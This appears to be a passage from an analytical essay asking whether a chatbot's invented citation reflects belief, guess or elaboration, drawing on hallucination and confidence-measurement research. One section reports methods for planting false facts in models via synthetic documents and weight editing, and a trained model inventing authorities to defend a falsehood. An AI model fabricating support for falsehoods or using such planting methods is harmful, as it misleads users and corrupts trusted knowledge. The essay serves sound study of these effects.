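When the student replies to the chatbot, the fox article is already part of the conversation. The student might ask for a summary of it or report that the library can't find it. The model's response is easier to observe than its activations. It is also more direct evidence of the model's attitude to the article, because Van Leeuwen defines factual belief by its effects: it guides behaviour in every setting, supplies the background for other reasoning and changes in response to evidence. Each of these properties can serve as a test.

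The tests need care because models do not retain invented details as people do. Writing "Hartley and Osei" does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The names exist only in the text of the conversation, which the model uses to generate each new token. Unless the chatbot saves notes between conversations, the names are absent from the next one. If the model then fails to mention the article, it is more like a person who has not yet thought of the article than one who has stopped believing in it. Tests that use a new conversation therefore measure whether the model is disposed to invent the same thing twice, while tests within one conversation measure how it treats a detail that is already there.

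### New settings and new wordings

Van Leeuwen illustrates independence of practical setting with his beliefs about Napoleon. He doesn't use them when he orders a pizza, but he would if the shop gave a discount for Napoleon trivia. If he only imagined that he was Napoleon, he would not tell the shop that he was, even with the discount on offer.

A practical setting is a kind of activity, such as make-believe, inquiry or arguing a case. Rewording a question does not change the activity. The small Llama model that swapped Greenland's polar bear for an Arctic fox was answering a factual question both times. A credence-like attitude might appear under one wording and not another, but so might a belief if the model retrieves it unreliably. Van Leeuwen allows for unreliable retrieval in people, since he exempts performance errors such as forgetting from this mark.

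To distinguish dependence on setting from sensitivity to wording, a researcher would need to test many wordings within each of several activities. If a model mentions Hartley and Osei in response to 60% of requests for reading on urban foxes and 5% of requests to check a bibliography on the same subject, however the researcher words them, its behavior depends on the setting. If the rate instead ranges from 5% to 60% across different wordings of the reading request alone, the model is only sensitive to wording.

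An attitude that depends on setting should return when the setting does. The Vezo villagers credit the dead with thoughts when they build tombs or interpret dreams, and presumably they have the same ancestors in mind each time. DeepSeek-V3 did not repeat any of its dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is evidence against a settled religious credence as much as against a factual belief. It is weaker evidence against a process like religious elaboration, because some religious invention is just as fleeting. Van Leeuwen cites the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's report that religious specialists among the Kwaio, a people of the Solomon Islands, improvise new details about their ancestors on the spot.

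Another test is whether a model still gives an answer when the reward for it changes. A penalty for mistakes can discourage a person from guessing a date, but someone who is sure of the date will still give it. GPT-5-mini gave more answers on SimpleQA when told to guess, so those extra answers depended on the incentive, as guesses do. Other models kept giving wrong answers under Kalai's heavy penalties, as they would if they held mistaken beliefs, though they may instead have applied the scoring rule badly.

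A change of role can also alter a model's answers. Gemma's answers to questions about chakras changed after a role-played conversation praising chakras, which is close to what Van Leeuwen means by a change of setting. However, chakras are a contested subject, and the conversation had already taken a side, so the result may not carry over to a page number that no one has discussed.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models objected to a false statement less often when a user assumed it while asking for information than when a user wanted it verified. The size of the gap varied between models and was smaller for the Qwen 3.5 models. The false statements came from users, but if models treat their own the same way, a student who asks for a summary of the fox article will tend to get one, even if the model might say the article doesn't exist when asked directly.

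That would be a difference between settings, but it would not show that the model has a special attitude to the article. A person might let a friend's mistaken remark pass at dinner but correct the same remark in an exam. Their belief stays the same, and only their willingness to contradict changes. A model that has learned to be agreeable could show the same pattern.

### Authors for titles that do not exist

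Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether models would stand by references they had invented in a new conversation. They gave six models 200 computer science topics and asked each model for the titles of five existing references per topic. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact wording found nothing. By that measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles, and the worst model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, invented 76.7%.

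They then adapted a police interview technique, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their stories. They asked the model in three separate sessions who had written each title, then had the same model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. Models often gave consistent authors for real titles and different authors for invented ones. For GPT-4, a randomly chosen real title had more consistent authors than a randomly chosen invented one about 88% of the time. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether a title existed and counting the yes answers worked about as well, at 89%. Both methods were much worse at identifying invented titles when used with the smaller Llama models.

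The varying authors are weaker evidence than they seem. The model had originally supplied only titles, so it had no earlier list of authors to contradict, and a person can be sure that a book exists while guessing at who wrote it. Asking directly whether a title exists is a better test of the model's attitude to it, and GPT-4's answers did tend to distinguish the titles it had invented from real ones. Agrawal and colleagues say that the model can, in that sense, "know" that it is hallucinating. Similarly, a librarian who confidently recommended a book, then doubted that it existed when a second reader mentioned it, would not seem to have believed in it.

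GPT-4 did name consistent authors for some invented titles. It made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization* and in two of three sessions named John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. These look like errors about real books, like those people make when they garble a title. The consistency comes from the similarly titled real books, so it does not show that the model had a stable belief in the invented ones.

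It therefore matters a good deal whether a reference has such a neighbour. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) separates models that invent references from those that name a real paper but get its details wrong. A model's answers about a misdescribed paper can converge on its real authors, but the fox article has none. The same work describes an earlier audit of published biomedical papers, which flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references with plausible titles and authors but identifiers that led to unrelated papers. Such a reference isn't even internally consistent, because its title doesn't match the paper its identifier belongs to.

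### Whether later text builds on an invention

Suppose the chatbot goes on to say that, since Hartley and Osei found foxes travelling further in winter, the student should do fieldwork in January. It has now drawn a conclusion from its own invention. Van Leeuwen points out that every class of attitudes trivially governs itself, so this inference does not by itself show cognitive governance, the second mark of factual belief. Children draw similar inferences in pretend play. In an experiment by Harris and Kavanaugh, a teddy bear "poured" pretend milk, and the experimenters asked children to dry the wet part of the floor. The children wiped directly under where the bear had poured, although nobody had pointed out the spot. They had used what they knew about real liquids to work out where the imaginary milk would land.

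Factual belief is distinctive in that it governs other attitudes. Research on whether models build on their errors mostly bears on the weaker claim that an invented detail affects the text that follows.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that the models could not reliably answer in a single step. In the first set, the question was whether a number was prime, and it always was. In the second, it was whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. In the third, it was whether a traveller could get from one city to another using a list of twelve flights, which was never possible. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then justified the answer. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions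 and GPT-4 on 16.6%.

For example, GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime because it is 3 × 3,577, which is actually 10,731. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 answered that it is not. Across the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of the false claims in its own justifications, and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these errors snowballed hallucinations, because the model stays consistent with an earlier mistake by making a claim it would otherwise reject.

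The recognition figures may be somewhat too high. Every number in the first set was prime, so "No" was always the right answer when the researchers asked about a proposed factor, and a model that tended to say "No" would have scored well. Checking for this would require knowing how often the same models also rejected true factors of other numbers.

If the figures are roughly right, the false factor fails the test of setting, because GPT-4 used it while defending an answer and rejected it otherwise. Van Leeuwen describes a human attitude that follows the same pattern, assuming something for the sake of argument. Someone who assumes that coffee causes cancer, to see what would follow, talks as if they believe it until the argument is over. The false factor also fairly closely resembles free elaboration. "10,733 is not prime" implies that the number has some factor other than 1 and itself, but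 nothing supports the claim that 3 is one.

Neither comparison is needed to explain snowballing, however. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training that teaches models to continue text consistently. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains it by associations between sequences of words. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the conversation strengthens the association with the false continuation, much as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. On that account, the word "No" raises the probability of text that usually follows "No, it is not prime", and such text usually names a factor, so the model need not have any attitude to either statement.

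These results are also now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2023, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut error rates to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights, because the models no longer had to answer before reasoning. When GPT-4 still failed, though, its answer contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time. The false factor also differs from the fox article in that GPT-4 could check whether 3 divides 10,733, while a model without a search tool has no comparable way to check whether Hartley and Osei wrote anything.

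More recent models repeat some of their false references. In the longer conversations that Fan and colleagues used to measure hallucination, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answer to a research question came up again in later answers:

| Model | Incorrect references in the first answer | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
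| GPT-5, thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Together, the models repeated 137 of 1,860 false references, or about 7%. Fan and colleagues connect this with their finding that hallucination became more common in later answers on law, research and medicine. They think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. That may be part of the explanation, but the models never repeated most of the false references, and the follow-up questions may simply have asked for finer details.

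A model can copy a title from earlier in the conversation whether or not it treats the work as real, so repeating a reference doesn't show that the model is reasoning from it. The low rates also don't show that the models had abandoned the other references, because the next question may have made them irrelevant. It would help to know how often the same models repeated their *correct* references. If they repeated both kinds equally often, they would be treating invented references the same way as recalled ones. The count of incorrect references may also include real works cited with a wrong detail.

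A proper test of governance would check whether a detail introduced in one activity carries over to another. Weisberg and Goodstein found that readers take most real-world facts to be true in the stories they read, since factual beliefs fill in what a story leaves out. So after a model has recommended the fox article, a researcher could ask it for a short story about a zoologist reviewing the literature in 2015. If the article works like a factual belief, it should be available as part of the story's background, along with real papers the model has mentioned. The researcher would also have the model invent Tobias the lighthouse keeper in a story and then ask it a factual question about lighthouses. Tobias should not appear in the answer. If the invented article carried over into stories as often as a real paper, that would be much stronger evidence that it works like a belief than repetition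 alone. The real paper, the false one and Tobias would need equal prominence in the conversation, since mentioning a name makes it more likely to come up again.

### Evidence and deference

Suppose the student pastes in the contents page of the journal volume that the chatbot cited, and the fox article isn't on it. If the chatbot has a factual belief that the article exists, it should now abandon that belief. It may well apologise and withdraw the reference, but it might have done the same if the student had only asked "Are you sure?"

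Deference can be compatible with responding to evidence. Van Leeuwen himself relies on a study by Kim and colleagues in which children heard two characters, a lion and a rhino, name familiar objects, one accurately and the other inaccurately. When the characters later named unfamiliar objects, the children relied more on the names given by the one who had been accurate. He takes this as a sign that their beliefs were vulnerable to evidence, since they were tracking which speaker deserved trust. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that models push back less on a false statement when the user attributes it to a textbook rather than a friend. Trusting a textbook more than a friend is generally reasonable, although here it led the models to let falsehoods stand.

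The test is therefore whether better evidence makes more difference than mere disagreement. If a model withdraws 80% of its invented references when the student expresses doubt and 82% when the student supplies the contents page, the page has made almost no difference. If the figures are 20% and 90%, most of the withdrawals are due to the evidence. Another test could set the evidence against the user's wishes. The student might explain that the essay is due tonight and already cites the article, say how much they hope it is real, and then paste in the page. A deferential model would tend to keep the reference, while a model that responds to evidence would drop it.

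The model's apology would not be enough to show that it had given up the invented reference. A person who loses a factual belief loses it involuntarily and stops acting on it, whereas a chatbot could retract the fox article and then include it in the bibliography ten messages later. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the model still uses the reference after retracting it. They would also have to choose the contrary source carefully. The biomedical audit found fabricated references in published papers, so a model that searches for a reference it invented may eventually find it cited in one.

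The result would distinguish some attitudes better than others. A religious credence should persist despite the contents page and change, if at all, in response to a special authority. A mistaken belief and a guess would be harder to tell apart, because both should change in response to the contents page. Someone who guessed at a reference has even less reason to defend it than someone who believed it was real.

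### How deeply a model holds a planted fact

The fullest tests of whether a model treats a falsehood as knowledge come from research on planting false facts in models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. These ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Another put the usual temperature for baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

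The researchers compared three ways of planting a fact. The simplest was to put a persuasive text at the start of the conversation. "Mechanistic editing" alters particular weights that connect a subject with an attribute. In "synthetic document finetuning", they had a model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, then trained Llama on these and as many ordinary web pages.

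Slocum and colleagues measured three aspects of what they call belief depth. *Generality* is whether the model uses the planted fact in tasks that do not mention it. For example, they might ask it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. *Robustness* is whether the model still treats the fact as true under scrutiny. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. *Internal representation* is whether the planted statement resembles true ones in the model's activations, which they checked with probes.

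| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | High, except for blatant falsehoods | Falls sharply under challenge | Resembles truth on an ordinary probe but not on a stricter one |
| Mechanistic editing | Low | Low | A stricter probe detects it |
| Synthetic documents | High, except for blatant falsehoods | High, except for the least plausible facts | Resembles truth on an ordinary probe; only the most plausible facts pass a stricter one |

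To build the stricter probe, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects they had left alone. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, so it had to find a general difference between true and false. Only false news planted with synthetic documents escaped detection. Among other things, the probe had learned to score statements lower when features for hypothetical scenarios were active, so the model may represent some planted facts rather like suppositions. Slocum and colleagues caution that the probe may instead have picked up on the style of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

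Generality comes close to two of Van Leeuwen's marks, because a fact that affects both oven code and a budget guides behaviour in different tasks and supplies background for inference. Robustness is harder to reconcile with his theory. Slocum and colleagues count resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief, whereas Van Leeuwen counts resistance to evidence as a sign that an attitude is not a factual belief. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a model that has read 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F has a lot of (misleading) evidence for it, and a sensible person with that much testimony would not give in to one opponent either. But the score doesn't show whether a model is weighing the evidence or ignoring it. Testing that would require giving the opponent steadily better evidence until a reasonable believer would give up.

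One of the planted facts behaves somewhat like a credence in Van Leeuwen's theory. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Similarly, some religious people profess that God is everywhere at once but remember stories as though he were in one place. A simpler explanation is that training left the correct law in the model alongside the false one, and the model uses different versions for different tasks.

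No documents support an invented reference, and it exists only in the conversation, so its closest counterpart in these experiments is the persuasive prompt. If the comparison holds, a model should use the fox article freely in related tasks but abandon it when challenged. The comparison may not be exact, since the researchers supplied the prompt, while the model invented the article.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, examined facts of this kind more closely, mainly in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the original model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They then trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, and tested it on facts it had not seen. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on the new fact without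 citing the prompt in 86% of simple questions, up from 9%. The belief was still fairly fragile, because when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it abandoned the belief more often than models trained on documents about that specific fact.

The trained model also invented details. In one example, it supported a false fact with a made-up authority and dismissed the true account as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger note that models trained on synthetic documents do the same. Since a model can embellish a falsehood that it otherwise handles much like knowledge, embellishment alone does not show that the model is treating the original claim as fiction.

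They also used a simple measure that would suit invented references. They gave the model the prompt "Is [name] real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The names included 24 of real things and 24 of fictional ones, some famous, like Hogwarts, and some newly coined, like the Ondari River. A researcher could run the same test on "the 2014 article by Hartley and Osei" just after a model has cited it, and compare the result with those for a real article and for Tobias.

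### What each view predicts

The error view's predictions depend on whether the invented detail is a mistaken belief or a guess, and the elaboration view's depend on whether it resembles a credence or fiction. The view that models have no attitudes makes few predictions of its own, because it implies that a model will produce whatever continuation training has made probable.

| Test | Error | Elaboration | No attitude | Where the predictions coincide |
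|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question in a new conversation | A mistaken belief returns; a guess varies | A settled credence returns; an improvised detail varies | Varies if the probabilities are flat | All three allow either result |
| A heavy penalty for wrong answers | A mistaken belief stays; a guess goes | A credence stays; fiction goes if the warning ends the storytelling | Depends on training | Belief with credence, and guess with fiction |
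| Later text in the same conversation uses the detail | Yes, if relevant | Yes, if relevant | Yes, by association | All three |
| The detail serves as real background in a different activity | A mistaken belief does; a guess does only as a possibility | No | Yes, while the text remains in the conversation | Mistaken belief and no attitude |
| The user objects without evidence | A confident belief stays, unless the model defers | A credence stays, unless the model defers | Depends on training | All three, if the model defers to everyone |
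| A good source contradicts the detail and the user wants to keep it | Both belief and guess go | A credence stays; fiction stays only as fiction | Depends on training | Belief and guess coincide, but credence differs from both |
| "Real or fictional?" in the same conversation | "Real" for a belief; unsure for a guess | "Real" for a credence; "fictional" for fiction | Whichever the conversation makes likelier | Belief and credence |

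## How far output can reveal a model's attitude

Anyone who runs such tests on a chatbot has to make three inferences to get from its text to the attitude behind it. The first goes from a sampled sentence to the model's probabilities, the second from those probabilities to its confidence in a proposition, and the third from that confidence to an attitude such as factual belief or imagining. Each inference can fail even when the others hold.

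### From a sentence to the probabilities behind it

A single answer shows only that the model gave it some probability. Repeating the question helps to estimate that probability, but it can take many attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.04 has a 44% chance of not appearing in twenty further attempts (0.96^20), so a researcher could easily dismiss it as a fluke.

The sampling settings also affect how often an answer appears. The formula that turns token scores x into probabilities is

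pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σ e^(xᵢ/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives "Leipzig" a probability of 0.5 as a composer's birthplace, "Dresden" 0.3 and "Halle" 0.2. At T = 0.5 the figure for Leipzig rises to 0.66, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.42. Another common setting, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, that set contains only Leipzig, so the model gives the same answer every time and looks certain.

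Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest sampling at a temperature of 1 with no top-p threshold, because these settings reproduce the probabilities that the model learned in training. They also point out that sampling still affects the answer when a user asks the model how sure it is. If the model gives "95%" a probability of 0.4 and "80%" a probability of 0.3, the figure the user sees depends on chance.

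A researcher who can read the token probabilities directly doesn't need this inference. Many commercial chatbots don't expose those probabilities, and repeated sampling can only estimate them.

### From probabilities to confidence

Token probabilities are about which word comes next, whereas confidence is about whether something is true. Keeling and Street make three claims about researchers who attribute confidence to models.

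The semantic claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to a model mean it literally. "The model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" can't be shorthand for a next-token probability, because it is about a film and its director. Besides useful numbers, many researchers say they want models to be honest about their own internal states, which assumes that models have such states. The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have degrees of confidence, but the evidence is inconclusive. The epistemic claim is that existing techniques may not measure this confidence even if it exists, in which case most published attributions could be false.

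The usual ways of measuring people's confidence are of little help with language models. Herrmann and Levinstein note that we can offer a person a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and see which bet they choose. A model can't receive the dollar, and the offer may not give it any incentive. GPT-5-mini did answer more questions when told that only correct answers would earn credit, but it may just have been following instructions.

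Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get confidence from token probabilities, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The researcher asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and calculates

confidence in p = A / (A + D)

where A is the total probability of every way of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" or "I couldn't agree more", and D is the total probability of every way of denying. For example, suppose the question is whether Hartley and Osei published the fox article. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, other forms of assent 0.05, denials 0.45, hedges such as "probably" 0.15, and irrelevant replies 0.05. The probability of "yes" alone would put its confidence at 0.30, and adding the other forms of assent would raise it to 0.35. The formula also leaves out the hedges and irrelevant replies, which gives 0.35/0.80,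 or about 0.44.

Keeling and Street consider a formula of this form and reject it. They agree that a reply such as "triangle" should not count, because it expresses no view about the question. But they see no principled reason to ignore "probably" and "unsure", which do express a view. They also don't see how to include these replies, since there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

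Hofweber and colleagues deliberately don't count hedges towards a model's confidence. They analyse "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the speaker's own state. If the comment counted towards the model's confidence, nobody could ask whether the model's comments match its confidence.

That is a good reason to measure the two separately, but the formula works badly for models that often decline to answer. If a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.98, "yes" 0.015 and "no" 0.005, its confidence comes out at 0.015/0.020, or 0.75, which would make it look fairly confident even though it nearly always says it doesn't know.

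Keeling and Street also object that equivalent questions can produce different probabilities, which makes any formula based on one wording arbitrary. Kim and colleagues provide evidence of how much wording matters. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions, using paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. With about ten paraphrases per question, the models gave the right answer at least once for 62% of the questions they had first got wrong. But these recoveries were unreliable. Across 30 paraphrases, Gemma answered the median question of this kind correctly only 17% of the time and Llama only 13%, and a few of those right answers may have been luck.

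A further check is whether the resulting figures are consistent. Suppose the formula gives 0.6 for both "Hartley and Osei wrote it" and "Hartley and Osei did not write it". One can score these figures by adding up their squared distances from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so that lower is better. The score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever statement is true. Assigning 0.5 to each would score 0.50 in either case, so the inconsistent figures are worse regardless of who wrote it. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any inconsistent degrees of confidence, some consistent set scores better whatever the facts.

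Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models that aim at truth must be consistent, but models trained only to reproduce text need not be, because that text is full of contradictions. Their definition of confidence does not require consistency, so in their view a truth-seeking model with these figures has confidence but is irrational. One could just as well conclude that the formula fails to measure confidence.

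### Stated against measured confidence

A model's stated certainty need not match its behavior, as with Gemma 2 and unfamiliar basketball players. Kim and colleagues studied a related mismatch by separating errors in flat statements from errors in hedged ones.

They add a third class, expressed uncertainty, to semantic illusions, which some rephrasing corrects, and confabulations, which no rephrasing corrects. The new class covers questions that the model never gets right but answers with doubt at least once. They classified each model's initial errors twice, once with instructions that asked only for an answer and once with an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

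| Class of error | Answer-only instructions | With an offer to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation, in their sense | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the confabulations disappeared when the model was allowed to answer "I don't know." The unhedged wording of the original answers was therefore a poor guide to whether the model would keep them when given that option. But a single expression of doubt is enough to remove a question from the confabulation class, so the model may still have answered most versions of the question without hedging.

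Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to answers in the expressed-uncertainty class, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucinations. These detectors missed 34% of confabulations under answer-only instructions and 50% of the few that remained after the offer, although the latter figure varied widely among the seven.

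Of these methods, those that rely on what the model says about its uncertainty were the worst at detecting confabulations, and those that read its internal activations were the best. For these errors, the activations contain signs of the error that the wording does not. This is fairly direct evidence that stated and internal uncertainty can differ, but it comes from two small models and only a few methods of each type.

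Developers can train a model to attach probabilities to its claims so that about 80% of the claims it marks "80%" are true. Keeling and Street quote researchers who worked on such training and warned that a model could do this by imitating a well-calibrated person. Calibrated statements can also differ from the model's measured confidence. Suppose a model's measured confidence is 0.95 for half of its answers about minor composers and 0.45 for the other half, and both figures match how often those answers are right. If the model learns to write "70%" every time, its statements will be calibrated on average, but every one will misstate its measured confidence. To close this gap, training would have to reward agreement between stated and measured confidence on each question.

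### From confidence to an attitude

Even a perfect measure of a model's confidence would not show what attitude the model has toward a statement. A tour guide can be as sure of Sherlock Holmes's address as of their own, even though Holmes is fictional. Researchers can read the truth of many statements from a model's activations, but Keeling and Street note that they could also do so if the model merely had desires about those statements, as long as the strength of the desires happened to correlate with the truth.

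Hofweber and colleagues distinguish belief from other attitudes by its standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, but someone who only imagines it has made no mistake. By this standard, a model trained only to predict text probably has no beliefs, because its internal states succeed if they help it predict the text. A false but simpler picture of the world would do equally well if it led to the same predictions. Later training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for these states, although human raters can only reward what they take to be true. Connecting the model to a camera, or choosing its training text for its truth, could also do this.

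Part of this account cannot be tested. Two developers might train identical models on the same true text, one because the text is true and the other because it is cheap. Under this account, only the first model could have beliefs, yet both would give the same answers and have the same activations.

Herrmann and Levinstein offer four conditions that researchers can test. An internal representation that marks claims as true or false counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets them, and the fox article could meet some more easily than others.

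- *Accuracy.* The representation should usually be right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. The fox article can't help meet this condition, but it needn't violate it either. A representation that is right about capital cities could simply be wrong about this article.
- *Coherence.* Rephrasing a claim should not change its mark, and negating it should reverse the mark. The article could pass if the model marks "Hartley and Osei wrote it" and "Osei and Hartley wrote it" as true, and "Hartley and Osei did not write it" as false.
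- *Uniformity.* The same representation should work across subjects, so the model would have to mark the article as it marks claims about cities or plants. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that models lack a single representation of this kind.
- *Use.* Changing the mark should change what the model does. If researchers reverse the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry", for example, the model might start recommending a newspaper for a walk in the rain. Reversing it for the fox article should make the model stop recommending the article and stop drawing conclusions from it.

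The page number is the hardest case for the last condition. Hardly anything else in the conversation depends on whether the article starts on page 212 or 213, so changing the mark would have little effect.

No single condition is enough. For instance, a representation of what most Westerners believe might be both accurate and coherent on the questions researchers use. One probe's accuracy fell from more than 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences.

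Meeting all four conditions would still not establish factual belief in Van Leeuwen's sense, because he requires factual beliefs to be independent of practical setting, and uniformity concerns only subject matter. He describes Marcus Ross, a creationist who held that the earth was less than 10,000 years old but earned a doctorate in geoscience with a dissertation on marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago. Someone who read only the dissertation would find consistent, well-supported claims about an ancient earth and would probably misjudge Ross's attitude to them.

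Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how stable a belief must be over time. Whether a model believes in a reference it invented depends heavily on this, since the reference may last for only one conversation.

### The refrigerator light

Studying Ross in both settings would not be enough if the researcher's questions created one of them. Van Leeuwen argues that anything that feels like a test of identity can activate religious credences, because they signal group membership. Asking a churchgoer about the resurrection may feel like such a test. The credence then seems to guide behaviour all the time, just as a refrigerator light seems to be always on because opening the door turns it on. To find out whether an attitude depends on setting, researchers therefore have to keep their subjects from feeling that their commitment is in question.

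A question can also have the opposite effect. Van Leeuwen cites experiments in which people reported less belief in supernatural beings after doing an analytic task such as a maths problem.

A question meant to reveal a model's attitude can also change it, because the question is part of the text from which the model computes its answer. "Can you recommend something on urban foxes?" makes the rest of the conversation look like a recommendation, whereas "Does this article exist?" makes it look like a reference check. The model might treat the same article as real in the first case and as doubtful in the second, and neither answer would show its attitude when no question is asked. A chatbot computes nothing between prompts, so it may have no attitude then, only dispositions to answer in various ways.

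However, this does not make the model's attitude credence-like. In Van Leeuwen's theory, questions activate a credence because identity is at stake, but prompts affect everything a model writes, including its arithmetic. Kim and colleagues changed many answers by giving the option to say "I don't know", which did not challenge anyone's loyalty.

Indirect tests reduce the problem. A researcher could have the model plan the student's afternoon at the library, without asking about the article, and see whether the plan leaves time to find the volume. This would show whether the article affects practical decisions when nobody has asked whether it exists.

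By itself, pressing a model to retract a claim is also a poor test of its attitude. Van Leeuwen remarks that he would deny that leaves grow on plants to save his life, whereas some people would die for a religious doctrine. He would still believe that leaves grow on plants. Similarly, a chatbot that drops a reference under pressure may have changed only what it says.

### The network or the character

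A chatbot's answers could reveal the attitude of the underlying network or that of the assistant the network plays. Suppose a network playing a knowledgeable assistant assents with a confidence of 0.9 to the claim that Istanbul used to be called Constantinople. If the prompt casts it as a weak student, its confidence falls to 0.4. The Minimal Assent formula yields both numbers but doesn't indicate which is the network's own confidence.

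Hofweber and colleagues say they measure only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers. Their method would not work for a model that had learned to lie, and they doubt whether we can make sense of what such a model believes apart from the text it produces. Role-play creates a similar difficulty without lying, because a model that accurately portrays a weak student will reproduce the student's mistakes.

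Keeling and Street presume that a model's confidence, if it has any, is encoded in its weights. A confidence estimate that changes with the role the model is playing would then be a distorted measure of the network's confidence, as would one that changes with the sampling temperature. But removing the role may be impossible. Even a plain question to a chatbot is addressed to the assistant, which is itself a role, and in the experiments on Gemma 3 described earlier, the internal signs of truth changed with the role the model was playing.

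The answer matters for the fox article because one view could be right about the network and another about the character. The assistant might factually believe that the article exists, like the professor in the novel, while the network guessed the reference, improvised it or had no attitude to it. The error and elaboration views may therefore disagree partly about whose attitude they are describing.

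To investigate whether doubt belongs to the network or to the character it plays, researchers can change the character and keep everything else the same. If the network's output expresses doubt that an article exists both when it plays a helpful assistant and when it plays a suspicious librarian, the doubt probably doesn't belong to the role. If the doubt appears only with the librarian, there is less reason to attribute it to the network.

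### One citation through five tests

Suppose a researcher wants to know what attitude, if any, lies behind the reference to Hartley and Osei. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The researcher resamples by putting the student's original request to the model in 100 new conversations, at a temperature of 1. The model cites an invented article in 80 of them and a real one in 20. The fox article appears four times, and the other invented articles are nearly all different. This variation counts against a settled mistaken belief or a settled credence that would come to mind whenever someone mentions urban foxes, but it is not decisive, because a zoologist who knows many articles would also vary their recommendations. A guess, an improvised elaboration and the absence of any attitude all remain possible.

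In another 100 new conversations, the researcher gives the full reference and asks whether the article exists. The model answers yes 35 times, compared with 75 times for equally obscure real articles and 33 times for references that a colleague made up. Because the rates for the model's own invention and the colleague's are so close, a stable mistaken belief is unlikely. A credence-like attitude remains possible, since the question might have created a setting in which it is inactive. Guessing, fiction and the absence of any attitude are as plausible as before.

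*Offer to abstain.* The researcher repeats the original request and adds that the model should say so if it does not know of a real article. Invented references fall from 80 to 20, and real ones from 20 to 18, so the model mostly withholds invented references. If real references had also fallen by three-quarters, to 5, the result would have shown only that the model had become more reticent. We would expect this selective drop if the model had been guessing, or if it had been writing fiction and the instruction made it stop. The drop is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. But a model with no attitudes could still have learned to decline when no particular reference is probable.

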